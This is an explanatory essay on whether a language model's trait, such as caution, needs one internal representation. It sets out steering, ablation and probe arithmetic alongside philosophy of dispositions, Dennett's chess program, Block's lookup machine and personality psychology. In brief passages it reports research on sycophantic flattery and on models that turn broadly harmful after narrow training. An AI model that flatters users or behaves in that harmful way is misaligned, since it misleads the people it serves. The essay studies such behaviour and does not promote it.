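# Whether a genuine model trait requires a unified internal representation

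## What the question asks, and how researchers look for a trait inside a model

People who use or study large language models often describe them with words for human character, such as cautious, sycophantic, honest or misaligned. They mean that a model tends to behave in a certain way across many conversations. Researchers have begun to look inside models for what produces these tendencies, and have sometimes found several separate mechanisms for a tendency that has one name. This revives a question philosophers already had about human minds and ordinary objects: can a system really have a trait if no single thing inside it produces the behaviour?

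Suppose a chat model is cautious about medicine, code and investments. When someone describes a rash, it lists warning signs and recommends a doctor. When someone wants a script that deletes old files, it adds a backup step, and when someone wants to put all their savings into one company, it suggests spreading the money. Now suppose this model has two versions that give identical replies on these subjects. In the single-variable version, one internal quantity rises whenever a mistake could do serious harm, and all the careful replies depend on it. The three-habit version has no such quantity. It learned to refer people to doctors from health leaflets, to make backups from well-reviewed code, and to recommend diversification from financial disclaimers, and changing any one of these habits would leave the others as they were. Is the three-habit version cautious?

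The versions may well behave differently outside the three subjects. Asked how to rewire a lamp, the single-variable version will presumably be careful too, while the three-habit version has no habit for wiring and might just give the instructions. So part of the question is about prediction, and tests on further subjects can settle that part. But researchers could keep adding habits to the three-habit version (for wiring, wild mushrooms, tax returns) until the versions behave alike on every subject anybody tries. A dispute over whether the patched version is cautious would then no longer be about behaviour.

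The question also matters in practice. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, a study of flattery and excessive agreement, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) warn that behaviours with the same label may not share a mechanism, so reducing one may not reduce the others. Training the three-habit version to fuss less about medicine, for example, would leave it just as fussy about code.

### Dispositions and their causes

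In philosophy, a *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever knocks it, because fragility is a tendency to break when knocked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the condition (the knock) the stimulus and the behaviour (the breaking) the manifestation.

A glass in packing material would not break if struck, but most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers say that the packing masks the glass's disposition to break. An operator's instruction never to add warnings could similarly suppress all of a language model's careful replies while leaving intact whatever used to produce them. Masking is a problem for the obvious definition, on which an object has a disposition just in case it would show the manifestation if the stimulus occurred. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman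 propose another definition, on which an object has the disposition if it would show the behaviour in a suitable share of the relevant cases. This suits systems that choose their words partly at random, but somebody still has to decide which cases are relevant and how much each one counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that decision as the hard part.

A *trait* is a disposition that lasts over time and shows in many kinds of situation. Fragility has some of this breadth, since a fragile thing may break when someone strikes, twists or shakes it. Most metaphysicians accept such "multi-track" dispositions, although E. J. Lowe denies that there are any. Even those who accept them warn against merging different dispositions that share a word, such as "poisonous to humans" and "poisonous to dogs". Caution about medicine and caution about code might be one multi-track disposition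 or two separate ones, and it is not obvious what would decide this.

The *realizer* of a disposition is the internal structure or process that produces it in a particular system. For example, some objects are fragile because their atomic structure is irregular, and others because the bonds between their molecules are weak. A property is *multiply realizable* if different realizers can produce it in different systems, or in one system at different times.

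In *Three Theses About Dispositions* (1982), Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argued that every disposition has a causal basis, which is a property or complex of properties that, together with the stimulus, is causally sufficient for the manifestation (or, where chance is involved, for the relevant chance of it). They argued that fragility cannot be identical with any of its bases, because the basis may differ from one fragile object to the next. They also argued that the basis causes the manifestation and the disposition does not. Prior and Jackson later described a disposition as the property of having some causal basis or other. David Armstrong, by contrast, identified each disposition with its basis.

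Their definition allows the three-habit version to have a causal basis, because a complex of properties can count as one. But while their fragile objects differ from one another, the three-habit version itself has more than one realizer, with one for questions about rashes and another for questions about scripts.

### How researchers find and test a direction

To look for a realizer in a language model one needs something to measure. Most current models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. This list is the token's *activation*. It typically has thousands of entries, and researchers treat it as a vector, an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Each layer updates the activation $h$ by addition, in two steps:

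$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h'))$$

Here LN rescales the vector, Attn (attention) brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Because every step adds to a running total, late layers can still use what an early layer added, and a researcher can intervene just by adding or subtracting a vector.

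An *activation direction* is a line in this space along which some property varies. The usual way to find one is the *difference in means*. The researcher collects a set $D^+$ of texts with the behaviour and a set $D^-$ without it, records an activation for each text, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

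Dividing $w$ by its length gives a vector $r$ of length 1, which keeps only the direction. The sets can be small. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used 32 prompts of each kind in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, a study of how models decline requests. Researchers differ on which token to record. Joad and colleagues used one just before the reply begins, and Vennemeyer and colleagues used the one at the end of the sentence. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a study of models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow task, averages over all the tokens of the answer.

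The subtraction preserves every average difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. If the cautious examples are also longer and more formal, $w$ will include length and formality as well as caution. For this reason, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* uses its direction as an aid to tracing, not as a measure of misalignment.

The simplest way to read the property from a new activation is to take its dot product with the direction, $h \cdot w$, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A *probe* does much the same with learned weights. It is a simple classifier trained to predict the property from activations. The extra training may not help much. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite a benchmark, AxBench, on which difference in means did as well as trained probes at changing a model's behaviour. With either method, a successful reading shows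 that the information is present in a form the method can extract, but the model might not use it.

To find out whether it does, researchers intervene. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the activation $x$ while the model runs, and *ablation* removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

$$\text{steering: } x' = x + \alpha r \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$$

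The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses its direction. Joad and colleagues steered at one chosen layer and ablated at every layer. They used a strength of 100 for Gemma 2 9B and 2.5 for Llama 3 8B, so models can't be compared by $\alpha$ alone.

Researchers disagree about how much an intervention proves. Vennemeyer and colleagues take systematic changes under steering as evidence that the direction is causally relevant to the behaviour. Joad and colleagues use the same operations to test whether a direction is relevant at all, but do not claim that the model's ordinary behaviour depends on it. Their caution seems sensible, because a large $\alpha$ can push an activation well outside the range that ordinary text produces, where the model's behaviour may have little to do with how it normally works.

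*Cosine similarity* measures how far two directions agree:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, and the lengths of the vectors drop out. Intuitions from two or three dimensions mislead here. A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, which looks like weak agreement. But in a space of 4,096 dimensions two directions picked at random typically have a cosine of around 0.016 in size, so 0.5 is very far from an accident. (Real activations do not spread evenly over the space, which raises the chance level somewhat.)

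Difference in means yields one direction per behaviour, while a *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation into many directions. Researchers train this separate network to convert each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then to rebuild the activation approximately from that list. Each entry is a *latent* with its own direction, and the rebuilt activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value. To find latents connected with refusal, Joad and colleagues counted how often each one was active on harmful prompts that the model refused and on harmless prompts that it answered, then ranked the latents by the gap. Researchers can also set chosen latents to zero, rebuild the activation and continue the model's computation from there.

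### The same steps with numbers

Suppose activations had only two entries, and consider four replies about medicine. The last column gives each reply's score along the direction $r$, which is derived below the table.

| Reply | Activation | Score $x \cdot r$ |
|---|---|---|
| cautious | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| cautious | (6, 7) | 9.2 |
| incautious | (1, 3) | 3.0 |
| incautious | (3, 1) | 2.6 |

The cautious replies average (5, 6) and the incautious ones (2, 2), so $w$ = (3, 4). Its length is $\sqrt{9 + 16}$ = 5, so $r$ = (0.6, 0.8). The reply at the top then scores 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.4. The cautious replies score 7.8 on average and the incautious ones 2.8. A very simple probe with its cut-off halfway between these averages, at 5.3, sorts all four correctly.

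A new reply has the activation (2, 1). Its score is 2.0, so the probe classifies the reply as incautious. Steering with $\alpha$ = 5 moves the activation to (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5), with a score of 7.0, well past the cut-off. The arithmetic guarantees only that the score has moved. Researchers have to run an experiment to find out whether the model now writes a more careful reply.

Ablating (5, 5) means subtracting 7.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6), which leaves (0.8, −0.6) and a score of zero. Ablating the original (2, 1) leaves the same activation, because the two differed only along $r$ and ablation removes everything along $r$. Ordinary incautious replies average 2.8, so ablation overshoots the model's usual incautious state instead of restoring it.

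A sparse autoencoder for this space might have three latents, with directions (3, 4), (2, 1) and (1, −2). It would express (5, 5) as one unit of (3, 4), one unit of (2, 1) and none of (1, −2). Setting the (3, 4) latent to zero leaves (2, 1), whereas ablation left (0.8, −0.6). The results differ because (2, 1) has a component along $r$, which ablation also removes. So "removing caution" can mean two different operations on the same model.

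Suppose the same subtraction gives the direction (8, 6) for code and (4, −3) for investments. The cosine similarity between medicine and code is then (24 + 24) / (5 × 10) = 0.96, and between medicine and investments it is (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0. The medicine probe's score will therefore rise with caution about code, though its cut-off may need adjusting. Moving along the investment direction does not change the score, so the medicine probe cannot detect caution about investments.

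### Three senses of unity

When researchers report that a trait is or is not "one thing" inside a model, they may have any of three arrangements in mind. A trait has a *single direction* if one line in activation space corresponds to it. It has a *uniform code* if the model represents it the same way in every context, so one method of reading it works everywhere. It has a *common control point* if different internal states all affect the behaviour through one shared stage, whatever form those states take. The single-variable version of the cautious model could easily have all three, while the three-habit version has none if its habits really are unrelated. With small changes, the cautious model can have some of these arrangements without the others.

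A model could have a single direction for caution without meeting the other conditions. This would happen if caution varied along one line in all three subjects, but high scores went with careful replies about medicine and investments and careless replies about code, and if separate machinery in each subject turned the score into words. A probe trained on medicine would then get the code replies backwards, and there would be no shared stage.

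A uniform code can exist without any single direction. Suppose that in every subject the cautious activations are (5, 0), (0, 5), (−5, 0) and (0, −5), and the incautious ones are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Every cautious activation has length 5 and every incautious one has length 1, so length identifies caution perfectly in every subject. But both sets average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero and the standard method finds nothing. If each subject again has its own machinery for acting on the length, there is no common control point either. Vennemeyer and colleagues allow for roughly this sort of structure when they note that the behaviours they separated may also share something non-linear.

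In the remaining arrangement, the states behind caution about medicine, code and investments lie along three perpendicular directions, and a probe for any one of them can't detect the others. But all three feed a later stage that sets how guarded the reply will be, and blocking that stage would remove the caution from every subject at once. Joad and colleagues describe something close to this for refusal, where steering along geometrically distinct directions acts like turning one shared "control knob". The later stage may have a single direction of its own. A claim that a trait has no single direction therefore needs to specify the layer, because it can be true of layer 10 and false of layer 20 in the same model.

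### Two opposed answers

On one view, the three-habit version is cautious as long as it reliably behaves carefully across a wide variety of situations. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel states the general principle in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*: brains and deep architectures produce a person's pattern of dispositions, but the pattern constitutes the trait, and anything with the same pattern would have the trait to the same degree.

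On the opposing view, careful behaviour is only evidence of caution, and a system has the trait only if something inside it corresponds to caution. Three unrelated habits would not meet that condition. *Representation Without Control* (2026) similarly argues that a language model can respond differently to different framings of a problem without encoding the construct that makes those framings meaningful to people.

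## The chess program that brings its queen out early

Philosophers had much the same disagreement about a chess program decades before it arose about language models. In the late 1970s Daniel Dennett, reviewing Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*, recalled a chess programmer's complaint about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Human beginners make the same mistake. Because the queen is the strongest piece, a player who moves it out in the first few turns often has to keep moving it away from weaker attackers. The remark was therefore useful to anyone playing against the program. But although the program contained explicit representations at many levels, none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

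Dennett concluded that the programmer had described a real feature of the program, one that emerges from its computations without being a separate item among them. This conclusion reflects a general view called *interpretivism*. To interpret a system, one assumes that it acts rationally, works out which beliefs and desires would make sense of its actions, and uses them to predict what it will do next. On this view, the system has those beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and they explain it best. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein) summarises the position as holding that whether the system also has internal states of a certain kind is not directly relevant. The view still excludes some things, since beliefs and desires explain the behaviour of people well but that of apples badly, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More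 Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*.

It is less clear how literally to take these attributions. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote Dennett's sketch of an emerging interpretivist consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, but people can't in practice avoid talking about them. On that reading, the programmer's remark was useful but not quite true.

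### Four ways to build the same habit

In *Inexplicit Information* (1986), Robert Cummins asked what would have to be happening in the program for the remark to be more than a figure of speech. The remark might mean only that the program plays as if it had the goal of moving its queen early. Cummins was interested in a stronger reading, on which information about the queen is somehow in the system and helps explain its play, even though no symbol expresses it. He described several programs that would fit the remark but work quite differently from one another.

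Cummins called one of them boring. Suppose the program has a rule that whenever circumstance C arises, it must form the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. The rule does not mention queens. But given the way the program opens, C usually arises early, when the queen has the highest rating, so the program regularly writes the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN into its memory. Someone could find this goal by inspecting the memory during a game, but would miss it by reading only the source code. Erasing the goal would stop the behaviour, and lowering the queen's rating would make the program bring out a different piece, presumably a rook. A new kind of opponent would change the behaviour only if it kept C from arising early. Cummins suspected that the real program worked this way. If so, it did have an explicit representation, and the puzzle disappears.

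In the next program the information is implicit in the *flow of control*, the order in which a program carries out its steps. Cummins's simplest example is a program that finds faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, the power supply must be fine, although nothing in memory records this. A chess programmer might try to hold the queen back in a similar way, by having the program examine moves by the lowest-rated pieces first and stop at the first acceptable one. But the scoring routine rewards aggression, which suits the later parts of the game. Suppose a move needs 6 points to be acceptable. On the third turn the best pawn move scores 3, the best knight move 4, the best bishop move 5 and the best queen move 7, so the program moves its queen. Twenty turns later a knight move scores 7, and the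 program stops before examining any queen moves.

Lowering the pass mark to 4 for the first ten turns would remove this program's habit without changing anything about queens. The habit would persist against most opponents, since weak pieces rarely have aggressive moves early in a game. But if an opponent carelessly left a pawn where a knight could take it, the knight's score might rise above 6, and the program might then move the knight instead of the queen.

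Cummins's third program depends much more heavily on its opponents. It has rather poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents exploit them until moving the queen is the only way to protect the knights. Because good opponents respond in similar ways, the queen comes out early in game after game. Cummins remarks that early deployment is really the opponent's goal, but he still counts it as a flaw in the program. He thinks it is in the program in the way that the location of his house is in driving directions that consist only of lefts, rights and counted intersections. The directions lead to his house, so in a sense they carry the information where he lives, but nobody could extract the address without following them on the ground or on a map. If they also use parked cars as landmarks, they work only while the neighbours park as usual, and can otherwise lead somewhere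 else.

The program would stop bringing its queen out early if it had better tactics for the centre, or if its opponents were worse. Against a beginner who failed to exploit the tactics, it would never bring the queen out early. Whether the program has a disposition to do so therefore depends on which opponents count. The same difficulty arises for any definition of a disposition by the share of relevant cases in which the behaviour occurs.

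Finally, the program might contain the instruction IF IT IS EARLY IN THE GAME THEN DEPLOY THE QUEEN. Deleting that line would remove the habit. With the line in place, the program would bring its queen out early against any opponent, as long as the queen had a legal move, because the condition depends only on the stage of the game.

The programmer's remark fits all four programs equally well when they play strong opponents. A tournament against beginners would distinguish the program with poor tactics from the one with the explicit instruction, and edits to the code would distinguish the rest. So even somebody who cares only about predicting moves has a reason to find out how the programs work internally. This alone is not an objection to interpretivism, because games against beginners are also behaviour, and an interpreter who had watched them would describe the programs differently.

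### Executing a rule without believing it

Cummins denies that even the program with the explicit instruction believes it should get its queen out early. He argues that the program executes the rule but does not represent it, except in the degenerate sense in which a rubber band represents the rule "if pulled, then stretch". Executing the rule amounts to being disposed to bring the queen out early. For a belief, Cummins requires at least a representation in the system that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and that evidence can count for or against. The instruction about the queen meets none of these conditions, though the program's record of where the pieces stand comes close to meeting them.

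Cummins argues that the chess program doesn't represent the instruction just because the program is stored as a file on a disk. The interpreter (the software that runs the program) reads this file, but the chess program never does, and if engineers built the same program directly into a circuit there would be no file at all. He also rejects the suggestion that the program has "procedural knowledge" of the rule, as a person knows how to ride a bicycle. He thinks the phrase has its uses, but not here, because the system has no access to the rule it is supposed to know.

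The distinction between believing a rule and executing it is about internal structure, but it can show up in behavior. Cummins's example is appliance repair. A novice believes that an unplugged appliance won't start, and reasons from this to checking the plug. An expert just runs the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug", and so works faster and makes different errors. One could extend this to chess. A program that believed queens should come out early might expect its opponents to do the same, recommend it when asked for advice, and give up the idea after enough defeats. A program that had only the instruction would do none of these things.

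Cummins's argument is compatible with the program having a disposition to bring its queen out early. That disposition has a single internal cause, something like a common control point, that one edit would remove, yet the program contains no representation of the disposition. A disposition can therefore have a single cause without being represented. Calling a model cautious normally means attributing a broad disposition to it, and Cummins gives no reason to think that a disposition needs a representation of itself.

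Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, suggests that the program tacitly *wants* its queen out but has no beliefs about it. On his account, a system tacitly desires an outcome if some trait of the system has the function of bringing that outcome about and no internal state stands for it. His example is a fungus that strangles roundworms, which people naturally describe as wanting to kill them. The account fits Cummins's programs badly. Chandler takes the program that tries weak pieces first to be designed to bring the queen out, but Cummins presents the early queen as a side effect of a design meant to prevent it. By Chandler's own definition, then, that program does not want its queen out.

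### Fodor's position, and Dennett's answer

Jerry Fodor thought that attitudes such as beliefs and desires required more than patterns of behaviour. On his view, something has an attitude if and only if it stands in a computational relation to an internal representation with the right content. Someone who believes that it is raining has a structure in the head that means "it is raining", and this structure is in the "belief box", which is Fodor's way of saying that it plays the causal role of a belief. Someone who wants it to rain has the same structure in the "desire box".

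In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor discussed the chess program and distinguished the rules by which a system thinks from the thoughts it has. The rules may be built in, but the data they operate on, such as the current position of the pieces, must be explicit. If the program never consults a rule about queens as a step in its operations, it never has the thought that the queen should come out, and the representational theory does not predict a representation of that thought. Chandler notes that Fodor and Cummins both treat the case as one of procedural knowledge.

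Fodor also accounted for everyday belief attributions that fail his test. People once applied the word "water" to many impure liquids, and chemists later found that H₂O was what made them quench thirst. Pure samples are the core cases and the others are derivative. Fodor held that people may likewise attribute beliefs loosely where no representation exists, but that the attributions explain behaviour only where one does. He argued that a belief must help to cause an action in order to explain it, and he did not see what other than an internal state could do so.

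Dennett gave several counterexamples. A pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic without containing any statement of them. In another example, a Frenchman commits a murder in Trafalgar Square, a detective arrests him on the spot, and one reader in London and another in Moscow learn of it from their newspapers. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed murder in Trafalgar Square, though they learned of it in different ways and may not share any internal sentence. This example is similar in spirit to the three-habit model, but it may not prove much. Chandler objects that each of the four can derive the statement from what he already knows and so make it explicit when asked. Fodor could accept implicit beliefs of this kind and still deny that they cause anything until they are made explicit.

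The deeper disagreement is over an assumption that Dennett (1991) attributes to Fodor in a later reply, *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*. The assumption is that an animal could believe one thing even if every consideration about how it lives and functions favoured attributing a different belief to it. A frog's eye, for example, responds to small dark moving things, which are usually flies. Fodor complained that evolution cannot settle whether the frog's state is about flies or about little black things. Dennett agreed but denied that there is any further fact to settle.

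Fodor's theory is about attitudes with a definite content, which we report with a "that" clause. Calling a model "cautious" does not obviously attribute such an attitude to it. A model might be cautious because it represents that mistakes have bad consequences, or because it has three habits that represent nothing of the kind. Fodor's argument would count only against attributing the *belief* to the model with the three habits. Critics of the three-habit version need a further argument to show that lacking the belief keeps this model from being cautious.

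### A machine that looks up every reply

A patient enough observer would discover the differences between the chess programs. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine whose differences from a person would stay hidden from such an observer. In this thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour and store them in a table. When a judge types an opening sentence, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine searches for one that begins with all three lines, and so on. For an hour it replies as sensibly as the people who wrote the table. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because any intelligence in its replies belonged to its programmers.

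Nobody could build this machine. Even if the judge had only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, a conversation of 20 turns would need around 10⁶⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. The machine is still a problem for interpretivism as a theory of what it *is* to have a mind, because such a theory has to cover merely possible cases. But in any system that people can actually build, good conversation remains strong evidence of something better than a table.

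Suppose that careful people wrote the table, so the machine reliably recommends doctors, backups and diversified savings. It is like the three-habit version, but with a separate habit for every conversation. Block's verdict that such a machine lacks intelligence is persuasive because people care how someone arrives at an answer, and a student who copies out the answer key shows no grasp of the subject. Fragility is different, because a glass that breaks easily is fragile whatever structure makes it break. Caution seems to resemble intelligence in some ways and fragility in others. If it means a tendency to give careful replies, the machine is cautious, and the table and search routine together are the causal basis of that tendency. But the machine isn't cautious if caution means weighing risks, which it never does.

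The search routine also shows that a common control point has to be specific to the trait. Disabling the routine would remove all of the machine's cautious replies at once, but it would also remove the reckless replies and the weather reports, so the routine does not unify caution in any interesting sense.

### Quasi-beliefs, and two tests for language models

An interpretivist has to say that Block's machine has beliefs, or else add a condition about its insides. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids this choice by introducing the term *quasi-belief*. A system has a quasi-belief that something is so if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as that of a system that believes it. Quasi-desires work the same way. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He argues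 that the language models people talk to have at least quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Chess programs that keep bringing their queens out have them too, and so, presumably, does Block's machine.

The word lets people discuss whether a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux, which affects the commands it will use, without first settling the philosophy of mind. It doesn't help decide whether the three-habit version is genuinely cautious, because that version would be quasi-cautious by the same definition. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the category is too broad. One could say that ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that turned people's statements back into questions, quasi-desires to know more about them, yet the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model does not feel like one of degree. Congdon thinks someone eventually has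 to find out whether a system has actual beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein use two tests: whether a language model has internal representations of the world, and whether it has robust dispositions to act. They are confident that language models have such representations. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited those activations, the model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. Li and colleagues also left out of its training all the games that began with one of the four possible first moves, and it played those games just as well, which suggests that it wasn't just looking up moves it had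 memorized.

But Goldstein and Levinstein also report evidence that Othello-GPT gets from the board to its moves through thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. If so, it resembles the chess program that represents the position of the pieces but only executes its rules. Finding that a model has a clear internal representation of the *situation* does not show that it just as clearly represents its tendency to respond in a particular way.

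Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that language models have robust dispositions to act. Slight changes of wording can change a model's behaviour considerably, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means. They suggest that each conversation might involve a different agent with its own goals, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind the variety. Coding agents that plan, test and revise over many steps strengthen the case for real goals. But several stages of training and layers of instructions shape what such an agent does, and Goldstein and Levinstein say that a patchwork of competing tendencies would weaken the interpretivist's case. That seems right only if the patchwork makes the behaviour less coherent, because an interpretivist has no other reason to object to divisions inside the system. The chess program is the opposite case,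 since its disposition is perfectly robust but the representation is missing.

Some of the stability that Goldstein and Levinstein asked about is now measurable. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They put 16 prompts to the models about each case. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, for instance whether to accept a bet at stated odds. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict all the answers about a case. For a yes-or-no decision $j$ they assumed

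$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes} \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where the logit of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The formula says that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely, with a tipping point that depends on the decision. The restriction is essential. With no limit on how $z$ may relate to the answers, one number could encode any behaviour whatever, and every system would pass.

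For the most capable models, $z$ inferred from one group of answers predicted the others well. Given two cases with different answers, the predictions ranked them correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models did much worse, and several changed their tipping points when the same decision was framed as a bet. So instability depends partly on capability, at least for one-off decisions like these, and the most capable models come much closer to what an interpretivist needs.

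The unity in this result is in the pattern of answers. Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from what the models wrote, without looking at activations, and they leave open whether a belief requires any particular kind of internal state. A lookup table like Block's, filled in with one of these models' answers, would pass their test with the same score.

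## Human extraversion, a trait with no agreed place in the brain

Personality psychologists infer hidden quantities from patterns of answers, as Smolin and Wilder did with language models. The best known are the Big Five traits: neuroticism, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Extraverted people tend to be outgoing, assertive and cheerful, and to explore their surroundings.

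The NEO-PI-R, a common questionnaire, measures extraversion with 48 statements, eight for each of six facets: warmth, gregariousness, assertiveness, activity, excitement-seeking and positive emotions. People rate each statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and their extraversion score is the total. Someone who scores 16 on every facet gets 96 out of a possible 192. Someone who scores the maximum of 32 for warmth, gregariousness and positive emotions and zero for the other three also gets 96, though the two people would behave quite differently in a tense meeting.

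A psychologist who calls someone extraverted is therefore making a rough prediction about how that person will behave in many kinds of situation. It is less clear whether the psychologist is also committed to a claim about something inside the person, such as a single cause of all their sociable behavior.

### The pattern as the trait

Schwitzgebel thinks it does not, since the pattern of dispositions constitutes the trait. He calls the general position *superficialism*, the view that readily observed facts about a thing settle entirely whether it has a given property. Someone who thinks extraversion is a brain state could agree that the brain state and the sociable behaviour always occur together, but would say that the brain state is what makes the person an extravert.

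Schwitzgebel's "surface" includes behaviour and dispositions to have certain conscious experiences and to move from one thought to another, but it excludes neural states and low-level architecture. An extravert is disposed to enjoy company as well as to seek it, so a salesman who chats to strangers all day and dreads every minute is at best a mixed case. In an earlier paper, *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel describes having a personality trait as matching a stereotype made up of dispositions. The stereotype of a hot-tempered person, for example, includes getting angry at small provocations and being slow to cool off. People can match a stereotype more or less closely, so traits come in degrees.

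Schwitzgebel thinks beliefs work the same way, and he defends this by imagining an alien whose internal architecture is as different from a human's as possible. The alien sees an online advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils, and exclaims something in its own language. It would never buy a pair, except perhaps as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Schwitzgebel expects most people to say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. He adds that a being with human architecture, but with no tendency to avoid the dungarees or to agree with friends who call them ugly, does not seem to have the belief.

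His other argument is about which words are useful. Suppose people invent the word "schmelief" for a state that produces all the same dispositions as belief but rests on a different architecture. Trina believes the dungarees are hideous, and Jordan schmelieves it. Anyone choosing a birthday present for either of them would want a word for what they have in common, and Schwitzgebel supplies "lululief". People would use this word most of the time, and would have to use it for new acquaintances, whose architecture they don't know. He concludes that "belief" meant lululief all along, or should have.

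This argument is strong for predicting behavior but weaker for changing it. Doctors need the word "fever" for a pattern that many infections share, but they also need the names of the infections, because a drug that cures one may do nothing for another. An engineer who wants to make a cautious model less fussy likewise needs to know what causes the caution, because a fix for one cause may not work on another.

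In a blog post, *How In-Between Cases of Belief Differ* (2015), Schwitzgebel also grants that wild, inexplicable patterns seem more forgivable in extraversion than in belief. Part of his explanation is that a creature needs its beliefs to be consistent because they keep track of its surroundings, while personality serves no comparable function. A person who is lively at parties and silent at work is simply extraverted in some settings. If this is right, the case for calling the three-habit model cautious is stronger than the case for saying it believes that mistakes are dangerous.

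### The objection from cognitive science

In *Against Dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that a scientific account of belief has to describe the mechanisms underlying it. Like Fodor, they take a belief to be a relation to a mental representation, and they look to cognitive science to discover what that relation is.

One of their arguments uses a card-sorting task. People told to pile up the spades and clubs work faster and make fewer errors than people told to pile up the cards that are not diamonds and not hearts, even though both instructions pick out the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form of the representation, since someone following the negative instruction has to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" each time. A dispositionalist can add "sorts slowly" to the list of dispositions, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum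 would then ask where that disposition comes from.

They also argue that dispositions cannot be causes in the way beliefs are. A disposition to act needs a mental event to trigger it, just as a fragile glass needs a knock to break. A dispositionalist could reply, with Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, that the disposition's causal basis produces the effects. But if that basis is neural, it will probably be an enormous set of unrelated brain states, which would not help explain why beliefs affect behaviour so predictably. If the basis consists of mental representations, the dispositionalist has come close to accepting the rival theory.

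Schwitzgebel replies that such research yields a science of humans, or of mammals, and that a general account of belief should not depend too heavily on details of human architecture. Otherwise it would rule out aliens and future AI systems as believers before anyone had looked at what they do. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* he adds that representationalism treats "a cartoon sketch of the mind" as a real structure. He again compares belief to personality, saying that it would be interesting to find the neural architecture behind human extraversion. But he does not think this would show what extraversion is, or that psychologists are unscientific for describing it only in terms of dispositions.

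The two sides are much closer on personality than on belief. In a footnote, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that traits such as the Big Five are standing dispositions. They say Barack Obama's conscientiousness is not a particular thing in his head that interacts with his perceptions to produce his actions. Calling someone conscientious still helps people understand why that person has no credit card debt and predict that the sink won't fill up with dirty dishes. They add that a fuller theory might find structures that cause the behaviour, and would then reduce the trait to those structures. So even these critics accept that someone can have a trait before anyone has found its cause, and deny only that naming the trait describes the mechanism.

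### Three models of a questionnaire

Psychologists argue about the same question in statistical terms. They have three main models of how a trait relates to the answers that measure it.

In a *latent-variable* model, the trait is a common cause of the answers. The simplest version has one factor:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\,\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

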